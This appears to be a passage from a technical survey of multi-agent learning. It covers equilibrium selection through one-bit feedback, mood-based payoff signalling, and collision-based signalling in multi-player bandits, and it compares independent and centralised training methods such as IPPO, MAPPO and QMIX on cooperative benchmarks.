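Even where convergence to Nash equilibrium is certain, the equilibrium can be a poor one. Ding and colleagues' basic algorithm starts every player at the uniform policy. With exact payoffs, the two drivers would then make identical updates forever, and each would end up taking the main road 75% of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, but each driver earns only 1.5 on average, less than either would earn in the two equilibria where they use different roads. Noise in sampled payoffs would eventually lead them to different roads, and chance would decide who gets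 the main road.

Gradient steps lead to a point where no player can improve alone, and a potential game can have many such points with very different payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues note that a Markov potential game therefore has no single value, unlike a zero-sum game. To reach a good equilibrium reliably, players need some way to coordinate their policy changes.

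## Choosing a good equilibrium: one-bit messages and signals sent through play

Players can miss the best equilibrium even if they all agree on which one it is. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, give a simple example, shown here with all payoffs divided by ten and player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
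| Player 1 picks A | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 1, 3 | 5, 5 |

Both $(A,A)$ and $(B,B)$ are equilibria, and both players prefer $(B,B)$. But against an opponent who plays A and B with equal probability, A earns 3.5 on average and B earns 3. Two gradient learners who start with equal probabilities therefore shift towards A and end up with 4 each instead of 5. Players with a common reward can also get stuck at a worse equilibrium in this way.

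### One random bit per player

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) showed that players can find the best equilibrium by each repeatedly broadcasting a single random bit. Each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, but not the other players' actions or rewards.

In each trial, every player draws a deterministic policy uniformly at random, and all of them play the resulting joint policy $\pi$ for a while. Let $U_i(\pi)$ be player $i$'s expected discounted return, and let the welfare $W(\pi)$ be the sum of all the returns. Player $i$ then broadcasts 1 for "content" or 0 for "discontent":

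- If it could gain more than a set tolerance by changing only its own policy, it sends 0.
- Otherwise it sends 1 with probability $\xi^{C_i-U_i(\pi)}$, and 0 if the draw fails.

The number $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every player. $C_i$ is at least as large as the highest return player $i$ can get, so the exponent is never negative.

With $\xi=0.1$ and $C_i=5$ in the game above, both players are certain to send 1 at $(B,B)$. At $(A,A)$, each sends 1 with probability 0.1, so both do with probability 0.01. At the other two pairs, both players would gain by switching, so they send 0. The players try all four pairs equally often, so $(B,B)$ gets 100 times as many joint endorsements as $(A,A)$.

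In general, if $\pi$ is an equilibrium up to the tolerances, the probability that everyone sends 1 is

$$\prod_i\xi^{\,C_i-U_i(\pi)}=\xi^{\,\sum_iC_i-W(\pi)}.$$

Because the players randomise independently, their probabilities multiply, which adds up the exponents. The total welfare appears in the result although no player knows it. Since all joint policies are equally likely in a trial, Bayes' rule gives

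$$\Pr(\pi\mid\text{all content})=\frac{\xi^{-W(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}\xi^{-W(\pi')}}\;\propto\;e^{\beta W(\pi)},\qquad\beta=-\ln\xi,$$

where the sum runs over all equilibria. With $\xi=0.1$, an equilibrium that is better by one unit of welfare gets ten times as many endorsements. This is the quantal response formula again, with temperature $1/\beta$, applied to whole joint policies instead of one player's actions.

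Each player counts how often each of its own policies was in use when everyone sent 1, then adopts the policy with the highest count. The players have to find their parts of the equilibrium separately because they can't see each other's policies. This works if the best equilibrium gets more than half of all endorsements, because each player's part of it then has the highest count. With $N$ equilibria and a welfare gap of $\Delta$ between the best and the second best, the theorem requires $\xi$ to be slightly below $N^{-1/\Delta}$. For ten equilibria, that value is 0.1 if the gap is 1 and $10^{-10}$ if the gap is 0.1. In the second case, an equilibrium whose welfare is one unit below $\sum_iC_i$ gets about one endorsement in ten billion trials.

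The best equilibrium must also be unique. In the earlier game, two drivers earn 3 and 2 on different roads but only 1 each if they share the main road. Adding a second side road identical to the first gives the game four equally good equilibria, with one driver on the main road and the other on either side road. Each driver is then on the main road in about half of the endorsed trials and on each side road in about a quarter. Both choose the main road because it appears most often, and together they earn 2 instead of 5. Drivers who could see each other's choices would avoid this by counting pairs of roads.

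Designers can change what the players optimise. If players use the logarithms of their returns in the exponent, they maximise the product of the returns, which favours more equal outcomes. If they have unlimited tolerance, they ignore equilibrium and maximise welfare over all joint policies.

### Regret and simulations

A player can't measure its return in a single step, so the players keep their policies fixed for a phase of $K$ steps, apart from random actions with a small probability $\lambda$. Each player uses the data to estimate the return of its policy and the return of a best response. In one version, the players explore for a fixed number of phases and then commit to their choices. In the other, each player broadcasts an extra bit before every phase to indicate whether it requests exploration, and all players explore if any of them requests it.

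Regret here means the welfare lost compared with playing the best equilibrium from the start. For both versions, Kiremitci and colleagues bound the expected regret after $T$ steps by

$$C_1+C_2\ln T+C_3\lambda T.$$

The logarithm comes from exploration. The last term arises because players judge their policies against opponents who sometimes act at random, so they may pick the wrong equilibrium. If $\lambda$ is too small to change which equilibrium ranks best, this loss disappears. Otherwise it continues forever, and the bound on it is loose. For example, with three players, $\gamma=0.8$, rewards between 0 and 1 and welfare equal to the sum of returns, $C_3$ is 300. With $\lambda=0.15$, the bound then allows a loss of 45 per step, although welfare can't exceed 15.

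The simulations used three players, three states and three actions, giving each player 27 deterministic policies and the group 19,683 joint policies. With unlimited tolerance and no random actions, the players explored for a million phases of 200 steps, trying each joint policy about 51 times on average. Over 50 runs, the average welfare of the policies they would have committed to rose quickly and levelled off close to the optimum. In a second set of games, with a tolerance of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.15$, welfare rose towards that of the best equilibrium, although joint endorsements were rarer.

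These results are better than the theory predicts. When the players maximised the sum of returns with unlimited tolerance, they used $\xi\approx0.79$. At that value the theorem requires the best joint policy to beat the second best by about 43 units, out of a possible 150. Randomly generated rewards are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

### What the players need besides the bit

Three players who each send one bit to the other two exchange six bits per phase, or 0.75 megabytes over a million phases. The other requirements are more demanding.

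Every bit has to arrive, because a player who missed an "explore" bit would play its best guess while the others tried random policies. Everyone's estimates for that phase would then be for a joint policy that the players hadn't meant to test. In the version that explores first, the players can reduce this risk by sending all their content bits together at the end, with error correction.

The players also need an agreed schedule for the phases. They search blindly through all joint policies, much like the random-search methods for general games. In a game with three states and two players who each have two actions, each player has 8 deterministic policies, which makes 64 joint policies. In games without a deterministic equilibrium, such as matching pennies, at least one player is always discontent unless the tolerances are large.

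Finally, the players must use the same $\xi$. If driver 1 uses 0.01 and driver 2 uses 0.1, driver 1's payoff counts twice as much as driver 2's. In the original game with one side road, both good equilibria have a welfare of 5. With this weighting, driver 1's favourite scores $2\times3+2=8$ and the other scores $2\times2+3=7$, so driver 1 is more likely to get the main road.

### Moods that spread through payoffs

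Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, had already found a way to maximise welfare in repeated one-shot games without any messages. Each player sees only its own actions and payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. It remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, and follows these rules:

- A content player repeats its benchmark action, but tries another one with probability $\varepsilon^c$, where $c$ is at least the number of players $n$.
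- If its action and payoff match the benchmarks, it stays content. Otherwise it adopts the new action and payoff $u$ as its benchmarks. It then stays content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and becomes discontent if not.
- A discontent player picks actions at random and becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ after each round.

If all players are discontent, the probability that they settle on a joint action $a$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{n-W(a)}$. This is the same product as with the random bits, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\xi$. Players no longer announce their moods, but changes in payoff serve the same purpose as a "discontent" bit. If player 1 settles while player 2 is still discontent, player 2's random actions soon change player 1's payoff, which usually makes player 1 discontent again.

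In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn $\tfrac12$ each, two defectors earn $\tfrac13$ each, and a lone defector earns $\tfrac23$ while the other player earns 0. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the players settle on mutual cooperation ten times as often as on any other pair of actions. They leave every pair at the same rate, so they spend about 77% of their settled time at mutual cooperation, even though it isn't an equilibrium. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to one in a million raises the share to about 97%, but with $c=2$ the players then stay at each pair, including the bad ones, for about 500 billion rounds.

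The method gets much slower with more players. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, tested it on a game with ten players and two actions each. Even with the best $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-5}$ and 0.5, the players chose the best joint action in almost none of the $10^{10}$ rounds, and their average welfare was about 11% below the optimum. This is probably because a content player experiments with probability at most $\varepsilon^{10}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten content players together make about one experiment per billion rounds.

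Pradelski and Young use moods to choose among equilibria. Their content players try new actions and keep them only if their payoff rises. A player whose payoff falls though it didn't change its action enters an intermediate mood, watchful, and becomes discontent if the payoff is still below its benchmark in the next round. A player whose payoff rises first enters another intermediate mood, hopeful, and then becomes content with a higher benchmark. Discontent players try random actions, which lowers other players' payoffs, so discontent spreads "by contagion". If the game has a deterministic equilibrium, the players spend nearly all their time at the one with the highest total payoff as experiments become rarer.

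Here too, "nearly" can imply a long wait. In the game at the start of this section, with Pradelski and Young's illustrative settings, two discontent players settle on $(B,B)$ with probability $\varepsilon^{0.10}$ and on $(A,A)$ with probability $\varepsilon^{0.12}$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the better equilibrium, $(B,B)$, is only about 10% more likely. To make it ten times as likely, $\varepsilon$ would have to be $10^{-50}$. Even with the most favourable settings the theorem allows, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-8}$, and the players would then stay at either equilibrium for roughly $10^{16}$ rounds.

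### When a payoff can't carry the signal

Both mood-based methods require interdependence, meaning that any group of players must be able to change the payoff of someone outside the group, whatever the players are currently doing. Otherwise discontent can't spread to everyone. Marden and colleagues give an example in which player 1 earns $\tfrac12$ from A and $\tfrac14$ from B, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 earns $\tfrac14$ at $(A,A)$, $\tfrac34$ at $(B,B)$ and 0 otherwise. The best total is at $(B,B)$, but player 2's discontent never affects player 1's payoff, and the players can spend a large share of their time at $(A,A)$ however small $\varepsilon$ is.

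A wind farm has the same problem, because a turbine slows the wind for those behind it but not for those in front. *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization* (Menon and Baras, 2013) fixes this by letting players broadcast their moods as well. A content player who receives a "discontent" bit usually becomes discontent too. We can draw an arrow from one player to another if the first can affect the second's payoff or send it a message. If every player can reach every other by following these arrows, the probability that the players choose a welfare-maximising joint action approaches 1, provided $\varepsilon$ falls slowly enough. A radio link from the rear turbine to the front one can therefore make up for the rear turbine's lack of effect on the front one's wind.

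All these methods depend on the players following the rules honestly. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, proved that for any payoff-based rule that always leads to the highest welfare, there is a game in which some player gains by using a different rule. In their example, two cooperators earn 0.5 each and a lone defector earns 0.8. Player 1 follows the rule but treats its payoff of 0.5 as 0.02 and its payoff of 0.8 as 0.9. The total then appears highest when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, so player 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Player 2 can't detect this, because it sees exactly what it would see if the false payoffs were real.

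Shah and Marden also proved that no payoff-based rule can guarantee the best outcome in every interdependent game if one player always repeats the same action or always acts at random. They suggest that communication or coordination might make the players more robust. But one-bit messages alone wouldn't stop the trick with false payoffs, because the receiver can't tell from a bit which payoffs the sender used.

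### Colliding on purpose

Players in the mood-based methods signal without intending to, but other learners use their actions as a deliberate code. In a multi-player bandit problem, $M$ players repeatedly choose among $K$ options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. If two players choose the same arm, they collide and both get nothing. The standard example is radios looking for free channels. The players do best if they occupy the $M$ best arms, one each.

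Researchers had believed that players without a communication channel must lose about $M$ times as much reward during learning as players under central control, and two published lower bounds seemed to prove it. Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, showed that both bounds were wrong, by giving an algorithm that violates them. It has four stages:

1. Players pick arms at random. Whoever doesn't collide keeps its arm. After about $K\ln T$ rounds, where $T$ is the planned length of play, everyone almost certainly has a different arm.
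2. For $2K$ rounds, players move through the arms in a fixed pattern and work out from their collisions how many players there are and what rank each one has. For example, players on arms 5, 7 and 2 get ranks 2, 3 and 1.
3. Players take turns on the arms to measure rewards, then report their results to each other. To send a 1, a player chooses the receiver's arm and causes a collision. To send a 0, it stays on its own arm. A total reward of 5 is 101 in binary, so the sender collides, stays away and collides again.
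4. Once the players know that an arm is among the best $M$, one of them takes it for the rest of the game.

Both players lose a reward in each collision, but they need few collisions because the time between reports doubles. The loss from communication therefore grows more slowly than $\ln T$, and the loss from exploration matches the centralised optimum up to a constant factor. However, the loss from communication also grows with $M^3$, which is 1,000 for ten players, whereas $\ln T$ is about 21 for a billion rounds.

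The algorithm needs no messages or shared seed, but the players must start in the same round, know that they did, use the same $T$ and number the arms in the same way. They must also see whether they have collided. If they see only their rewards, a 0 may come from either a collision or an unlucky draw, so a sender has to repeat each bit for about $\ln T/\mu$ rounds, where $\mu$ is the average reward of the worst arm. With $T=10^6$ and $\mu=0.1$, that is about 140 rounds per bit. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021) likewise uses very low rewards as signals for players who are never told about collisions.

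*Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) begins a proof with two players who can talk to each other and share random numbers, and bounds how often they need to talk. It then removes the shared random numbers and replaces the players' messages with collisions.

### Never colliding at all

*Coordination without communication* (Bubeck and Budzinski, 2020) took the opposite approach. Its two players choose among three arms and, with very high probability, never collide. If Alice planned to take the best arm and Bob the second best, they could collide when two arms are nearly equal, because Alice may rank arm 1 first while Bob ranks it second. The players need a plan under which small differences between their estimates never lead them to the same arm. The regret of their strategy is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, close to the best possible. *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player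 Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) extended this to any number of players and arms.

These players never collide, so they can't use collisions to send signals. They rely on a shared random seed, and they must also have different roles. In the first round no player has any data, so two players with the same program and the same seed would choose the same arm. If they added private random choices, they would still sometimes collide.

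### What "no communication" can mean

Players who are banned from sending messages can still communicate through rewards, as in matching pennies. Banning only the actions that players take in order to signal, such as deliberate collisions, would be difficult because an observer couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary exploration by the actions alone. Both give up reward now for information that increases reward later.

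Boursier and Perchet conclude that assuming a common start is "basically equivalent to allowing communication", and that researchers should drop the assumption unless they intend this. They also give an algorithm for players who join at different, unknown times and see only their rewards. Each player tries arms at random until it has identified the best arm that seems free, then stays on it forever. Other players who try that arm get a long run of zeros and conclude that it is taken. The regret is still logarithmic in $T$, but it grows with the inverse square of the differences between arms. If the good arms differ by 0.01, that factor is 10,000, whereas the inverse without squaring would be 100.

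Even here, the zeros carry a message. The difference is that it needs no code, because a player occupies an arm to earn rewards, and others can read the result without having agreed on anything. The definition of a fully independent learner makes the same distinction, because it restricts what players arrange in advance and not what they learn from their rewards:

| Method | How players influence each other's choices | What they arrange beforehand | Fully independent? |
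|---|---|---|---|
| Kiremitci and colleagues | Broadcast bits | Phases, common $\xi$ | No |
| Marden and colleagues; Pradelski and Young | Changes in payoffs | Common parameters | Yes |
| Menon and Baras | Changes in payoffs and broadcast bits | Common parameters, falling $\varepsilon$ | No |
| Boursier and Perchet, common start | Deliberate collisions | Start, $T$, phases, numbering of arms | No |
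| Boursier and Perchet, different starts | Occupied arms | Common time slots and finishing time | Yes |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Almost not at all during play | Seed and roles | No |

By this definition, the players who use moods are fully independent, even though their method works only because their payoffs carry signals. The players in the last row learn almost nothing about each other from their rewards, but they aren't independent, because they settled in advance what the players in the other rows have to find out during play.

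## Teams with a common reward: independent learners against centralised training

Players who always receive the same reward have no conflict of interest, but they can still end up at the wrong equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed this with the climbing game, in which both players earn the amount in the table:

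| | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b | Player 2 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks a | 11 | $-30$ | 0 |
| Player 1 picks b | $-30$ | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ are equilibria, and $(a,a)$ is the best outcome.

### Why learners miss the best joint action

An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions, based on the rewards that followed. Early in learning, its partner still picks actions more or less uniformly, so the estimates approach these averages:

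| Action | Player 1's average reward | Player 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $-6.33$ | $-6.33$ |
| b | $-5.67$ | $-7.67$ |
| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both players therefore start to favour c and receive a reward of 5. Player 1 then discovers that b yields 6 against c and switches, after which player 2 can raise the reward to 7 by switching to b as well. They stay at b because the team receives a penalty of 30 if either player tries a alone. If player 2 plays only a and b, a is player 1's best action only when player 2 chooses a at least 73% of the time.

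A one-shot game with a common reward is a potential game. Claus and Boutilier proved that independent Q-learners in such a game reach a deterministic equilibrium with probability 1 if their exploration fades suitably, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

They also studied joint-action learners, which see the partner's actions and can learn the whole table, including the 11. To choose an action, each learner weights the table's entries by how often its partner has played the matching action. Against a uniform partner, action $a$ is again worth $-6.33$. The learner's table includes the reward of 11 for $(a,a)$, but its estimate of how often its partner plays $a$ is too low for it to choose $a$, and the same is true of its partner. In a simpler coordination game, joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent ones. The extra information helped more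 when it guided exploration. In a related game, learners that rated each action partly by the best reward it could lead to found an optimal equilibrium every time.

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, found a similar pattern when two predators hunted two prey on a grid. Central learners kept one table for all 25 joint actions of a team. In the main version, each agent averaged over its partner's possible actions. In a second version, which follows the textbook rule, both agents carried out the joint action with the highest value. With fast prey and unlimited stamina on a $5\times5$ grid, the textbook version cut the time to make two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On an $8\times8$ grid, it was 6 to 15% slower than the main version. Untried joint actions looked best because all values started at zero and most rewards were negative. In the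 four larger-grid settings that Atif and Atif replayed, the joint action with the highest value was one the team had never tried in 80 to 94% of visits.

### Ignoring bad results

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a remedy that doesn't require seeing the partner's actions. Their learners are optimistic: they raise an estimate after a good result and ignore bad ones. In a game with several states, the update is

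$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{Q(s,a),\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

In the climbing game, player 1's estimates for a, b and c become 11, 7 and 5, and player 2's become 11, 7 and 6. Both players choose a.

If there are several best equilibria, the players could still choose actions from different ones. Lauer and Riedmiller's learners therefore keep their current action until they find a better one. Suppose $(a,a)$ and $(c,c)$ both give a reward of 10. Because the reward is common, both players receive their first 10 at the same time, and both adopt the actions that produced it. A later 10 from the other pair is no improvement, so neither switches.

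*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) reports that this method provably finds optimal policies in deterministic games with a common reward, but can fail if rewards are noisy. Suppose $(b,b)$ gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but the optimistic estimate of b rises to 14, above the 11 for a. The players can't tell whether the zeros come from chance or from a partner's experiments, so they ignore them.

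Matignon and colleagues ran each method 500 times on three versions of the climbing game. The table gives the share of runs that found the best joint action, and a dash means they didn't test the method.

| Method | No noise | Some rewards noisy | All rewards noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Lauer and Riedmiller's optimistic learning | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
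| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Hysteretic learners lower their estimates too, but more slowly than they raise them. Recursive FMQ moves between an action's average reward and its highest reward, depending on how often the highest occurs. It works only in single-state games.

Researchers still use optimism against this problem. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests it on a small grid where agents that fail to meet at the best location receive a penalty of 10. Optimistic learners mostly chose that location, whereas risk-neutral ones tend to settle for a safer but worse one. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimistic estimates to guide exploration.

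### Training together and acting apart

Most teams of artificial learners train in a simulator, where one operator controls all of them. Centralised training with decentralised execution takes advantage of this by letting the algorithm use the full state and every agent's observations and actions during training. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations.

One way to centralise training is to use a central critic, a network that estimates the value of the current situation. The agents learn from these estimates whether an action did better or worse than expected. In MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the policy gradient method PPO, the critic receives the full state. The operator discards the critic after training and keeps only the policies. IPPO, the independent version, gives each agent a critic that receives only that agent's observations.

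Another approach is value decomposition, in which each agent has its own Q-values and training fits a combination of them to the team's reward. VDN sums the agents' Q-values. QMIX combines them more flexibly, using the full state, but the total must never fall when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then maximise its own Q-values without consulting the others.

Neither approach reliably solves the climbing game. The game has only one state, so MAPPO's central critic gains no extra state information. If VDN fits a sum of individual values to uniformly explored data, its estimates are 8.8 for $(c,c)$ and $-9.2$ for $(a,a)$, because the sum reproduces the averages that led the independent learners astray. QMIX can't represent the payoffs exactly either, because whether a is better than b depends on the partner's action.

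Many of these systems also use parameter sharing, in which all agents run the same neural network. The network also receives each agent's identity, so agents can still behave differently (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*). Training adjusts the shared parameters using the sum of all agents' errors, so every agent learns from everyone's experience.

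| Method | What an agent's training uses besides its own observations, actions and the common reward |
|---|---|
| IPPO, separate networks | Nothing |
| IPPO, shared network | Common parameters and everyone's experience |
| MAPPO, separate networks | Full state, or everyone's observations |
| MAPPO, shared network | Full state, common parameters and everyone's experience |
| VDN | Everyone's Q-values |
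| QMIX | Everyone's Q-values and the full state |

Only the agents in the first row can be fully independent. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (2025) points out that independent Q-learners who don't communicate can't share parameters, because each agent would have to send its weights and experience to all the others before updating. With five agents, each with a network of 100,000 four-byte weights, sending the weights alone would take 8 megabytes per update.

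Outside a simulator, the common reward can also require communication. If a warehouse rewards every robot whenever one of them delivers a shelf, all the robots have to receive a signal about each delivery.

### The independent learners that shared a network

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) challenged many researchers' expectation that teams would need central value functions for hard tasks. In this challenge, known as SMAC, each agent controls one unit with limited sight, and the team fights units run by the game's built-in AI. On the corridor map, IPPO won 80% of test games after 10 million steps, compared with 0% for MAPPO. On 6h_vs_8z, another hard map, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO 9%. The MAPPO figures came from a separate paper, but a direct comparison also favoured IPPO on several hard maps.

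The learners needed PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update. Without it, they did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for the loss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping suppresses the updates that would disrupt the other agents' learning most.

However, their agents shared the parameters of both the policy and critic networks. The experiments therefore show that IPPO can work without a central critic, but not that independent learners can work without sharing parameters.

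Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without parameter sharing, using five random seeds each. The table shows the highest average return during training for some of the tasks. In the warehouse tasks, robots earn a reward only for delivering requested shelves.

| Task | IPPO, shared | IPPO, separate | MAPPO, shared | MAPPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
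| StarCraft, 2s_vs_1sc | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 13.4 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 19.4 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 4.6 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 31.8 | 14.1 | 49.4 | 38.7 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 19.8 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 13.8 |

On 3s_vs_5z, the shared network accounted for nearly all of the improvement and the central critic for almost none. On 3s5z, the reverse was true. Both helped in the warehouses, where deliveries are rare and agents benefit from learning from each other's successes. The advantage of sharing didn't appear statistically significant when averaged over all tasks and algorithms, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

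Readers therefore can't tell from the word "independent" in a benchmark table whether the agents shared a network. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) both treat parameter sharing as a form of centralised training. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives IPPO with parameter sharing its own name but lists both versions under decentralised training. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of how foraging agents develop a language, explicitly removes parameter sharing from its PPO learners.

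### Newer comparisons

SMAC is now a weak test of coordination. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) explains that its successor, SMACv2, generates new scenarios because policies that hardly react to what happens could solve parts of the original. Scores on SMACv2 are also much lower. After about 3 million steps, QMIX won 26% of games and MAPPO 18% in one five-against-five scenario, and MAPPO won 1% in a ten-against-eleven scenario.

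Neither version contains many traps like those in the climbing game. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the payoffs in both are nearly monotonic, so a good action usually stays good when teammates choose differently. A method designed to escape poor equilibria barely beat QMIX there.

IPPO's early success also depended on frequent rewards. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), where rewards are sparse, IPPO won no games on the easy map 3m, where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had reported a 100% win rate. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that IPPO and MAPPO remain competitive on most of the original StarCraft tasks it tests. On SMACv2, however, it reports that a newer method,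 which estimates how much individual agents and groups contributed to the reward, clearly beats the methods it was compared with. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds that many algorithms that lead on StarCraft and simulated football can fall behind standard methods on other cooperative tasks.

Atif and Atif's comparison avoids the problem of shared networks, because each independent learner has its own table. Central learners did worse than independent ones in both roles. As predators they took up to 18 steps longer to capture their prey, and as prey they were caught up to 24 steps sooner. The difference was statistically significant in all 24 comparisons on the larger grid and in 22 of 24 on the smaller one.

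Even independent learners with separate tables can share a rule for breaking ties. In the usual implementation, a learner that rates several actions equally picks the first on its list, here a move to the right. Every copy of the program follows this rule, so it works as a convention. When both teams used the same method on the larger grid, captures came sooner with independent learners than with central ones in five of six settings. Once the independent learners broke ties at random, as the central ones already did, captures came sooner with central learners in five of six.

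### Passing parameters to neighbours

Agents without a central trainer can still cooperate by communicating with their neighbours. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) considers agents that each receive a private reward but share the goal of maximising the team's average reward. An agent that learned only from its own reward would not account for its effect on the others.

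*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out one of their algorithms. Each agent $i$ keeps a vector $\omega_i$ of critic parameters, which estimates the team's value of every joint action. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It adjusts $\omega_i$ using its own reward, which gives $\tilde\omega_i$.
2. It sends $\tilde\omega_i$ to its neighbours and forms a weighted average of what it has received,
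$$\omega_i\leftarrow\sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\omega_j.$$
3. It adjusts its own policy using the critic. It never sends its policy to anyone.

Suppose three agents stand in a line and hold the values 9, 0 and 0 for one parameter. At each exchange, every agent takes a weighted average, with a weight of one third on each neighbour's value and the rest on its own. After one exchange the values are 6, 3 and 0, and after two they are 5, 3 and 1. They approach the average of 3, although the agents at the ends never communicate directly. Information about everyone's rewards spreads through the network in the same way.

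Besides exchanging messages, each of these agents must see the state and every agent's action, because the critic rates joint actions. An agent that sends 1,000 parameters to each of four neighbours transmits 4,000 numbers at every step, whereas occasional single bits are enough to select a good equilibrium in small games.

In *Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (2025), agents average their rewards rather than their parameters over the network, so each message is a single number. For an accuracy of $\epsilon$, they exchange on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ numbers, compared with $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for one earlier method with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants, with $d=1{,}000$ the new method needs 100 numbers instead of 2,300 at $\epsilon=0.1$, but 10,000 instead of 4,600 at $\epsilon=0.01$.

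Agents can also communicate less often by making several local updates to their critics before averaging them with their neighbours' critics, as in *Finite-Time Global Optimality Convergence in Deep Neural Actor-Critic Methods* (2025). *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) extends the exchange of critic parameters to competitive and mixed settings with continuous actions.

### What a score shows about equilibrium

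With a common reward, a very high score is evidence of equilibrium. An agent that gains by deviating raises the whole team's reward, so if a team earns within 5 of the highest possible return, no agent can gain more than 5 by deviating. If the team already wins every game, no agent can raise its win rate by deviating.

A score below the maximum does not by itself show whether a team has reached an equilibrium. In Papoudakis and colleagues' climbing game, the highest possible return over 25 rounds is 275. IPPO returned 175, or 7 per round, which is the payoff of the worse equilibrium. Independent Q-learning with separate networks returned exactly 150 in all five runs, or 6 per round. That is the payoff of $(b,c)$, where player 2 could still gain by switching to b. This is easy to see from the payoff table, but nobody has such a table for StarCraft, where a win rate of 60% could come from a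 poor equilibrium or from no equilibrium.

A score also doesn't show why a team failed. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a low reward can result from incompatible choices or from one agent acting badly on its own. A good score doesn't prove coordination either. Atif and Atif's trained predators often reached the prey together, but mostly from the same side, and the pair rarely captured more than their separate skills would explain.

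A more direct test is to freeze every policy but one and train the remaining agent against them. If that agent improves, the policies weren't an equilibrium, but if it doesn't, it may have failed to learn the best response. Atif and Atif ran a version of this test, retraining both prey against frozen predators. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 11 to 47 steps longer than the old ones. This shows that a pair of prey could exploit the predators, though perhaps one prey changing its policy alone could not. In the other settings, the new prey were still improving when training stopped, so the test was inconclusive.
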